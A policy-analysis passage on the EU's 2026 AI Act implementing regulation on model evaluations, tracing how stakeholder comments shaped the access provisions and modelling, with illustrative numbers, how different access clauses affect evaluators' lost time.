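The Commission published a draft of its regulation for comment in March 2026. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), the draft's list of possible types of access ended with "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". AI & Partners, a business association based in the Netherlands, objected that this was "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard". It wanted the regulation to refer instead to "access necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives".

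The association had a point, since a company that gives its own staff little access would seem to owe the Commission less access too. But its alternative would have removed one of the few parts of the text that a developer can check without guessing. The final regulation keeps employee-level access and adds that access "is not limited to" it, so a restrictive company can't use its internal rules to limit the Commission's access. It also requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, which addresses part of the complaint about proportionality.

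In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) welcomed the list of access types, partly because it would reduce the risk of long legal battles, and made seven recommendations. The final text clearly reflects only part of one, on the independence of experts. Experts must now declare their interests, and the Commission may end an appointment if an expert's independence comes into serious doubt. Uuk may not have prompted this change, because the Commission's scientific panel rules already required such declarations. The final text omits Uuk's proposed 12-month ban on experts taking jobs with AI developers after their appointment ends.

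Two of Uuk's other recommendations would have made access more definite, but the final text adopts neither. Uuk wanted the regulation to mention versions of a model from before the developer applied its safety measures, as well as the version with safeguards, and wanted the length of an evaluation to reflect the model's complexity and risk. The Commission can still request a version without safety training, but it may have to defend the request as "appropriate", which would have been much easier if the regulation had explicitly mentioned such versions.

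The regulation also doesn't adopt these four recommendations:

- publish a summary of each evaluation's findings and let civil society groups submit evidence
- set out when the Commission can impose penalties that grow until a developer complies
- treat the identity of a company that complains about a developer as confidential
- allow emergency measures after proceedings have opened, and confirm that they cover models already on the market

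One change gave developers more time to answer preliminary findings. The draft allowed at least 14 days, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, and the final text allows at least 21. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

### Six requests under three drafts

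To see how much a combined clause might help, suppose the evaluator has 30 days before release and makes six requests. It wants raw reasoning traces, a version of the model without safety training, the ability to fine-tune the model, a second model that the company uses only internally, and the incident logs. It also wants a tool, invented after the law was passed, that translates a model's internal signals into readable text.

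The legislature could have chosen any of these clauses:

- **List only:** the developer must provide query access, raw reasoning traces and incident logs on the first day.
- **Open duty only:** the developer must provide all access "reasonably necessary" for the evaluation, and nobody can rule on a dispute within the 30 days.
- **Combined:** the developer must provide the same listed items on the first day, plus anything else the evaluator requests unless the developer shows that the evaluation doesn't need it. An official rules on disputes within ten days.

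The numbers below are illustrative. The developer provides only what it thinks it has to. Under the open duty, it disputes every item, hands over the traces and logs after ten days, and refuses the rest. Under the combined clause, it disputes every item that isn't on the list. The official orders it to provide three of those items but agrees with the developer that the internal model is irrelevant to evaluating the model about to be released. The table shows how many days the evaluator goes without each item.

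| Request | List only | Open duty only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning traces | Granted at once: 0 | Disputed, then granted: 10 | Granted at once: 0 |
| Version without safety training | Outside the clause: 30 | Disputed throughout: 30 | Disputed, then granted: 10 |
| Fine-tuning | Outside the clause: 30 | Disputed throughout: 30 | Disputed, then granted: 10 |
| Internal-only model | Outside the clause: 30 | Disputed throughout: 30 | Disputed, then refused: 30 |
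| Incident logs | Granted at once: 0 | Disputed, then granted: 10 | Granted at once: 0 |
| New tool | Outside the clause: 30 | Disputed throughout: 30 | Disputed, then granted: 10 |
| **Total days lost, out of 180** | **120** | **140** | **60** |

On average, the evaluator goes without each item for 20 days under the list, 23 under the open duty and 10 under the combined clause. But the comparison is a little unfair to the open duty, because only the combined clause provides an official who can settle disputes.

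If the open duty had the same official, the evaluator would still have to prove that it needed each item. It could probably do so for the version without safety training and for fine-tuning, but not for the new tool, because no outsider has used it yet. In the next table, both clauses have the same official, and the time a ruling takes varies.

| Time to a ruling | List only | Open duty only | Combined |
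|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 120 | 72 | 39 |
| 10 days | 120 | 100 | 60 |
| 20 days | 120 | 120 | 90 |
| No ruling within 30 days | 120 | 140 | 120 |

The open duty does better than the list only if the official rules in fewer than 20 days. The combined clause does best if a ruling arrives in time. Otherwise, it loses as many days as the list alone, because the developer can ignore the presumption until the evaluation is over.

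The contents of the list matter about as much as the official. If the legislature also named the version without safety training and fine-tuning, the list alone would lose only 60 days. The combined clause with the shorter list and a ten-day ruling would also lose 60 days, but it requires an official. With the longer list, the combined clause would lose 40 days. A longer list takes more work to write, but as in Kaplow's comparison, lawmakers do most of that work once. A legislature that can't provide quick rulings should therefore put its effort into the list.

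The example counts only the evaluator's lost time, not the developer's legal costs or the risk of a leak, both of which rise as access expands. It also gives every item the same weight, although the evaluator might learn more from the version without safety training than from everything else combined. The official's decision about the internal model depends on how the law defines the purpose of an evaluation. If the law expressly covered risks from internal use, the evaluator would probably win that dispute too.

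A ten-day wait still takes up a third of the 30-day evaluation. Drafters could reduce the lost time by letting the evaluator use a disputed item on the developer's hardware until the official decides, except where even brief access could do lasting damage. They could also have the evaluator submit its requests two weeks before the evaluation begins, so that rulings would arrive before the first test. Early submission works only for requests the evaluator can foresee. An evaluator that finds something strange on day 12 and needs another log to explain it would still wait until day 22 for a ruling.
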